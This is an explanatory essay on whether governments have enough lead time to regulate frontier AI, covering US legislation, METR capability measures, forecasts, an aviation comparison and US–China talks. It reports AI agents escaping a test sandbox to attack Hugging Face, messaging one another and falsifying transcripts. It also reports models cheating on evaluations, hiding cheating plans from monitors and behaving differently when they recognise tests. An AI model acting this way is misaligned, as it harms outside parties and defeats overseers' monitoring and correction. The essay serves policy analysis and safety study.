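Most leading developers are American, and in early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. In June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that this review is voluntary and that the administration cut it from 90 days to 30 to address industry concerns. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

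The government can move much faster when it already has the legal power. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Willison (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Like the grounding of the 737 MAX, the order was binding and took effect almost immediately. But it concerned access to released models rather than loss of control, and it didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones.

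Congress has moved more slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal testing body limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It is only a discussion draft. If it became law, emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

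Perhaps none of the three will pass soon. Democrats won both houses in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

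### How fast the systems are improving

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, times human experts on a large set of tasks and then has the models attempt them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon can finish about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need only minutes.

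METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It may have begun doubling every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been close to four months.

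The time horizon has become less reliable as models have improved. The longest tasks in the original set took people about 16 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer. Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

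METR released a new test with longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the skills that AI research needs, but warn that this progress has become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving at tasks a computer can check automatically, such as coding, but were weaker at tasks that need judgement.

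The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and finds a steadier trend. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is consistent with task length doubling repeatedly, because equal steps on such an index can correspond to equal multiples of task length. But there is little sign in the index that progress sped up again during 2026.

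The models that companies keep to themselves may be improving faster than the public ones. In November METR published a partly redacted report on Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether anything will slow the trend.

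*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that the usual charts exaggerate what AI can do at work. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' use of AI. Real research tasks are messier than test problems. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results had predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published comparable detail, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's report on that company.

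### What happens in 28 months

If a quantity doubles every *D* months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*D*).

The table applies this to time horizons.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months (first 737 MAX crash to grounding) | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 18 months (SAFE AI Act, from passage to most duties) | 23 times | 6 times |
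| 28 months (report of the ozone hole to treaty) | 128 times | 16 times |

If the horizon starts at 16 hours, after 28 months it would reach about 2,050 hours at the faster rate, roughly a year's work for one person. At the slower rate it would reach 256 hours, a little over six working weeks. A law on AI may therefore apply to very different systems from the ones lawmakers had in mind. Diplomats negotiating limits on CFCs did not have this problem, because the chemicals did not become more destructive during the talks.

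The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. If the horizon doubled every four months for 13 years, the time from the CFC theory to the treaty, it would exceed four billion working years. No trend of this kind lasts that long, and nobody knows when this one will slow. A horizon 128 times as long also would not make a system 128 times as dangerous. A model might become dangerous at some threshold, which could come early, late or never, and it might handle long, well-defined tasks but still fail at messy ones.

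### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known forecast of rapid AI progress in April 2025. In its scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over programming at a leading company early in 2027. They then automate the company's research into more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, and far exceed human researchers by the end of the year. The group has since revised its dates, but Naam notes that it still expects such a change fairly soon. Mowshowitz interprets METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that the world is several months ahead of the scenario.

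The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much slower course. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction.

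The two groups are partly forecasting different things. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Kokotajlo's scenario requires only AI that can do AI research. A system could become dangerous long before it met the panel's definition. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so AI may reach even the panel's milestone before 2050.

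### The case that change takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for a long lead time in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. But a new capability changes little until somebody builds a product with it, people start using the product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of these steps has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

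Economists found that electric motors had little effect on factory productivity until almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. To gain much from them, owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, give workers more autonomy and train them differently. Early use of AI also appeared shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but the number of users is still a poor measure of how much an organisation has changed.

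Adoption is slower still where mistakes can hurt people. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as one sign of sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. Engineers needed more than two decades to develop driverless cars because they could not let the cars learn by crashing freely, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself.

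Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether greater capability leads to loss of control. They argue that a capable system can do great harm only if it gains power, so they would focus on limiting that power instead of trying to guarantee that the system has the right goals. An operator can give the system only the access it needs, monitor it, keep its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this anyway, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation where market incentives aren't enough.

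Kapoor and Narayanan's account fits Naam's data and the weak results on judgement in METR's November test. Kapoor was not surprised by those results, according to Newsroom America, but said researchers needed to do much more work. If he and Narayanan are right, governments have decades of lead time and can learn from AI's early failures much as they learned from air crashes.

### Danger before adoption

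A critic could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories and still expect danger sooner. They write that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed at which researchers improve it matters much less. But a developer can use a new model internally months before releasing it to customers. It doesn't have to sell a product first, and its staff already know how to use AI.

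The Hugging Face breach began this way, in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside users and incidents that happen outside structured testing. So the bill, as written, might not have applied to the breach.

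Automated research could make this gap more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's role in developing AI will probably grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes off. METR's report on Anthropic is consistent with gradual growth, but a doubling of the pace in about a year is hard to reconcile with a timescale of decades, at least inside that company. A government that waited for effects on productivity or jobs might not notice the faster pace until much later.

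This reply implies a shorter lead time only if a system can cause severe harm from inside a laboratory. The July breach shows that such a system can damage an outside company, but not that it could escape control permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would also work inside a laboratory, provided the developer applied them before its models could get around them. Their analysis explicitly excludes military AI, where governments might deploy systems in secret and accept more risk than a hospital would.

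### Can AI speed up safety research?

AI might also help people solve the safety problem faster. Anthropic tested this in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) with a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to teach a stronger one. It is a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the strong model's potential improvement that the weak teacher manages to bring out:

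(result − weak model's performance) / (strong model's best performance − weak model's performance).

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude, sharing their findings, reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The result is impressive, but Anthropic chose a problem with an automatic score, which most alignment problems lack. When the researchers tried the best method on one of Anthropic's production models, they found no statistically significant improvement. Some of the copies also gamed the score. One had the strong model choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually right, instead of learning from the weak teacher.

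In one safety task in METR's November test, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems. The task had no automatic score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Current models therefore seem more helpful when people have already defined success, which is often the hard part of alignment. Researchers also have to check the results, which is especially difficult if they suspect that the system producing them is misaligned.

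Even excellent automated research would not necessarily leave more time. Suppose AI makes safety work *s* times as fast and progress towards dangerous systems *c* times as fast. If *E* consists mainly of technical work, the timing condition becomes

*A* + *E*/*s* < *L*/*c*.

Faster research doesn't shorten *A*, because legislators still have to hold hearings and win votes. With *A* = 4 years, *E* = 4 and *L* = 10, people have two years to spare. If AI then doubles the speed of both kinds of research, *A* + *E* falls to 6 years but *L* falls to 5, so they miss the deadline by a year. Automated research helps only if it speeds up safety work considerably more than other AI research, or if governments have already acted.

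### When the condition is met

If Congress passed a strong law in January 2027, which would be very quick, and the law had an 18-month delay, most of it would apply from July 2028, a little over five years after the March 2023 letter. Regulators might need another three years to hire evaluators, and developers might need the same time to make the safeguards work. The three years is a guess, and assumes somebody discovers safeguards good enough to require. *A* + *E* would then be a little over eight years, ending in mid-2031.

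| Assumption | When severe or irreversible harm becomes possible | Lead time from March 2023 | *A* + *E* < *L*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | late 2027 | under 5 years | No |
| A date between the forecasts | 2035 | about 12 years | Yes, by under four years |
| Expert panel's median for general intelligence | 2050 | about 27 years | Yes |
| AI as normal technology | decades away, if ever | decades | Yes |

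The later dates in the table may overstate the time available, since harm could come well before AI outperforms every kind of professional. Even if the European rules prove strong enough on their own, they don't change the first row, because they began to apply in August 2025 and putting them into practice over three years would take until August 2028.

Developers could lengthen *L* by slowing down, but the delays announced or proposed are short. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). At a four-month doubling time, 90 days is about three-quarters of one doubling. A single wait of that length would not change any answer in the table, but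 waits repeated for each new generation of models could add up to years.

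## Can AI be made safe by trial and error, as aircraft were?

Even a long lead time helps only if people have a method that works. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* using aviation's method for frontier AI, with regulation modeled on the FAA.

### Amodei's proposal

Until then Amodei had mainly supported transparency laws. He thought that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have demanded pointless work and missed the worst dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. By 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. Under his proposal:

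- Outside evaluators would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected.
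- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026).

The June proposal gave the government power only over releases. The FAA's power starts earlier, since an American manufacturer needs its permission even to fly a prototype. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this law would also let the authorities stop a developer from training a dangerous model or using it internally. That would close an important gap, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the best-known AI incident of 2026.

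Amodei also wrote that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need stricter measures than he proposed.

### The Hugging Face breach

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which take actions on a computer by themselves, and left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

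AI agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of its servers and copying some private data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model.

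Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. They attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, which makes the breach an extreme case of specification gaming. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and a few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack joined in. The attack did not improve their results, because they had misunderstood the scoring.

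OpenAI published a technical report with a chronology, and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds some details. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
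| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. The managers who handled the outage in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of the communication in May. The FAA had made a similar mistake with its data on close calls before the 2025 collision over Washington.

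### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the test and stopped all use of the research model. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI already had such monitors in July but was not running them on this test. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. It is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

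Aviation learns from accidents in much the same way, but more incidents followed after OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work on its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* adds that OpenAI has reported that agents leaked users' images and breached websites.

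Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. If other developers had heard about the earliest of these breaches in the spring, they might have checked their own tests sooner. Airlines had the same problem in 1974, when United's warning about a dangerous landing approach never reached TWA.

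The September incident doesn't prove that OpenAI learned nothing. Some failures also recurred in aviation, as the second Comet and 737 MAX crashes showed, and companies that look harder for incidents will find more of them. But a flaw in an aircraft's design stays the same while engineers work on it, whereas each new AI model may be better than the last at finding a way around the safeguards.

### Comparison with an air-accident inquiry

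OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a total of six days. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. The table compares these arrangements with an NTSB inquiry.

| | NTSB inquiry | Hugging Face inquiry |
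|---|---|---|
| Independence | Federal agency separate from the industry and its regulator | OpenAI investigated itself; METR and Redwood took part by agreement |
| Powers | Can demand evidence by law | Depended on OpenAI's consent |
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Publication | The board decides what to publish | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
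| Follow-up | Public recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer | OpenAI wrote its own plan, which METR and Redwood did not assess |

The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The outside investigators also couldn't run the main model. METR wants investigators to be able to run it and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

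Unlike air investigators, Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on the system they were investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them far too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them. The transcripts were also less trustworthy than a flight recorder, which a crash can damage but the aircraft doesn't falsify. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

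The inquiry's one clear advantage was speed. Both reports came out about five weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The NTSB needed about a year for its final report on the Washington collision, and a frontier model may be obsolete in that time. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, so OpenAI's involvement was not unusual in itself. The bigger weakness was that nobody could make OpenAI show more than it chose to.

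Follow-up was also weaker for OpenAI than in aviation. After the Washington collision, NTSB officials acknowledged, in a letter to Congress, a bill intended to address all the board's recommendations. No outside body made a comparable list of recommendations for OpenAI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a federal agency to investigate AI incidents.

Courts can also demand evidence. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit is meant to assign blame, which gives employees a reason to say as little as possible. This is partly why aviation separates safety investigations from legal proceedings.

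OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other organisations deeper access to its models and staff. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that other evaluators have argued against such ties in an open letter.

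### Does AI have what aviation had?

Better investigations would make AI more like aviation, but the FAA's method also depends on features of aircraft themselves.

**Stable designs.** Aircraft models stay in service for decades, but AI developers replace their best models within months. Some lessons still carry over because developers reuse their training methods. For example, OpenAI thinks its agents started sending forbidden messages because it had trained models to work together on other tasks. Engineers could fix the 737 MAX by rewriting a particular piece of software, but AI developers usually have to retrain a model and then check whether its behaviour has changed.

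**Measurable failure rates.** AI is easier to measure than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run a model millions of times. If each run independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, which is feasible for short tasks.

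A model's failure rate depends heavily on the conditions. After the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software it uses for customers. The rate in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another. Copies of one model also share the same flaws and can influence one another, as the agents did in July, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent tests. For the same reason, a second copy checking the first is a much weaker backup than a separate hydraulic system is supposed to be.

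Trial and error depends on noticing failures, and plane crashes are hard to miss. AI failures can be harder to notice. OpenAI didn't spot the activity that led it to its own agents until six days after the attack ended, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack. A model that quietly gave bad advice or weakened a safety experiment might leave even fewer signs.

Trial and error requires time to correct mistakes. Hugging Face, OpenAI and everyone else survived the July breach and could respond to it, but that would not be true of a permanent loss of control.

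The FAA also knows what to test for, because regulators wrote many of its rules after accidents. AI evaluators have far less experience to draw on. Amodei says Anthropic's voluntary rules have sometimes led the company to put most of its effort into requirements that mattered little, while missing some of the biggest risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a similar proposal from OpenAI, notes that the measurement methods and assessing bodies mostly don't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors.

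### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think better testing would not solve the main problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can't use trial and error to make superintelligent AI safe, meaning AI that is far better than humans at almost every mental task. Their reasoning can be set out in steps:

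1. Developers train AI systems without being able to choose or inspect their goals directly, so a system that behaves well in training may have goals that nobody intended.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be able to escape correction and overpower humanity.
3. Until then, developers can test their safety methods only on systems that are too weak to do this.
4. The methods will then have to work on a system that is strong enough, under conditions that no earlier test reproduced.
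5. If they fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. One of their comparisons is with space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. Some probes have been lost to faults that no ground test revealed.

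Almost by definition, developers can practise only on systems they can still correct. The disagreement is about how much they can learn from that practice. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew this distinction in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn how to do so from earlier experiments and failures.

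### Gradual progress and informative failures

One reply is that AI capability grows gradually. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, the first dangerous system will closely resemble one that developers have already tested. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that their argument relies on a sudden jump in capability and that they do little to defend this assumption.

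They can answer that even gradual progress eventually produces a first system that can escape, and that a small improvement may be enough to produce it. In a minor example, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet on 8 May and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using information that agents had left for one another. Wijk and colleagues also found that in July the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. So a group of agents can suddenly become more capable without a new model, and tests of single agents may not reveal this.

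Another reply is that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. The July breach supports this. OpenAI learned, with fairly little harm done, that its models were too reluctant to give up on impossible tasks and too willing to accept instructions from one another. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, but added in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get".

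She may be cautious partly because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Later systems might not, and developers could accidentally train them to hide their cheating. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to leave the plans out but often kept cheating. A fix that seems to work on a weak model may therefore make a stronger one harder to check.

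### Models that recognise tests

Developers can also look for dangerous behaviour before they release a model, by putting it in situations where it could deceive them or resist being shut down. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

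A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its users' or developers' wishes. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

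Car regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can also monitor models in real use, but by then the models may already be able to do harm.

Tests can make models look more dangerous than they are in normal use. OpenAI's agents behaved much worse in the July test than the same models do with the usual customer safeguards, partly because they were trying to pass it. Evaluations can therefore find dangerous behaviour, as this one did while harming Hugging Face, but a model that passes one may still be unsafe.

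David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned over the company's reliance on trial and error. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that "the time for trial and error is over" if AI capabilities really are accelerating this fast. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that no single mistake causes a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that those industries learned to do this from disasters that killed thousands of people. AI companies can copy the general principle of having backups, but they have few accidents of their own from which to learn which backups they need.

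## Can companies and governments coordinate on AI?

Extra layers of protection take time to build, and a developer that takes the time may fall behind one that doesn't. A few American companies make the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Each company has more reason to slow down and build these protections if it expects the others to do the same.

Let *g* be what a developer gains by pressing on while its rivals wait, and *h* the harm it expects to suffer from its own haste. Let *p* be the chance that the others notice, and *s* what it loses when they respond. In a simplified picture, the developer waits if

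*g* < *h* + *ps*.

A chief executive who thinks that rushing could kill everyone may need only some assurance that rivals are waiting too. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated will wait only if the expected penalty for rushing is large, which requires both inspections and punishment. Voluntary restraint therefore works best among people who already agree that the danger is serious.

### The record of 2026

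| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of leading AI companies publish an open letter on the pace of development | No |
| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models after an agent gets past its internet restrictions | No, OpenAI decides when to resume |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | No |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | No |
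| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | No |
| 16 November | The United States tightens limits on China's access to advanced chips | Yes |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree on "minimum guardrails" | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delayed training run and a 14-day waiting period | No |

The only step in the table that anyone has a legal duty to follow is one that the United States took against its rival.

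*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. It calls for evaluators inside every company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China. In his November sequel, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

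Anthropic's decision to move the start of its next training run from November to January shows how much a company will do alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff for security work and helped them fix more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. The company did not indicate how serious most of the problems were, but fixing that many suggests that even a six-week delay can be useful.

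Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference is roughly what the inequality predicts, since a company loses ground to its rivals if it waits alone but not if a common rule makes them all wait. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

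In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver has to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that runaway self-improvement would take six generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

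### Competing to be safe

Amodei calls his theory of how one company can change the others a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to spread practices that require little sacrifice. It probably works less well for long delays, because a rival can gain more from an extra three months than it loses in recruits.

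Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that it can raise other companies' standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this also makes them race harder towards superintelligence. He thinks it is not worth it because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei acknowledges the tension, and says a company further back can also influence the rest, though less strongly.

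A federal law would apply to all American developers. It would also avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors agree to hold back their products. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the rules.

OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) judges Amodei's plan to be more detailed, with clearer limits, than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

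The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December. By the end of January it should have minimum internal controls in place, and a board committee should have met to review its compliance. These steps could reveal weak controls, but none limits how quickly a company improves its models. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the announcement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

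### The United States and China

Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside their trade talks in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the talks would be held by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and China announced a round for November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

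Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails", but admitted that they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that held AI back. A day later he promised "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

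The two governments describe the meeting differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. The article also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has said how either government would check the other's military systems.

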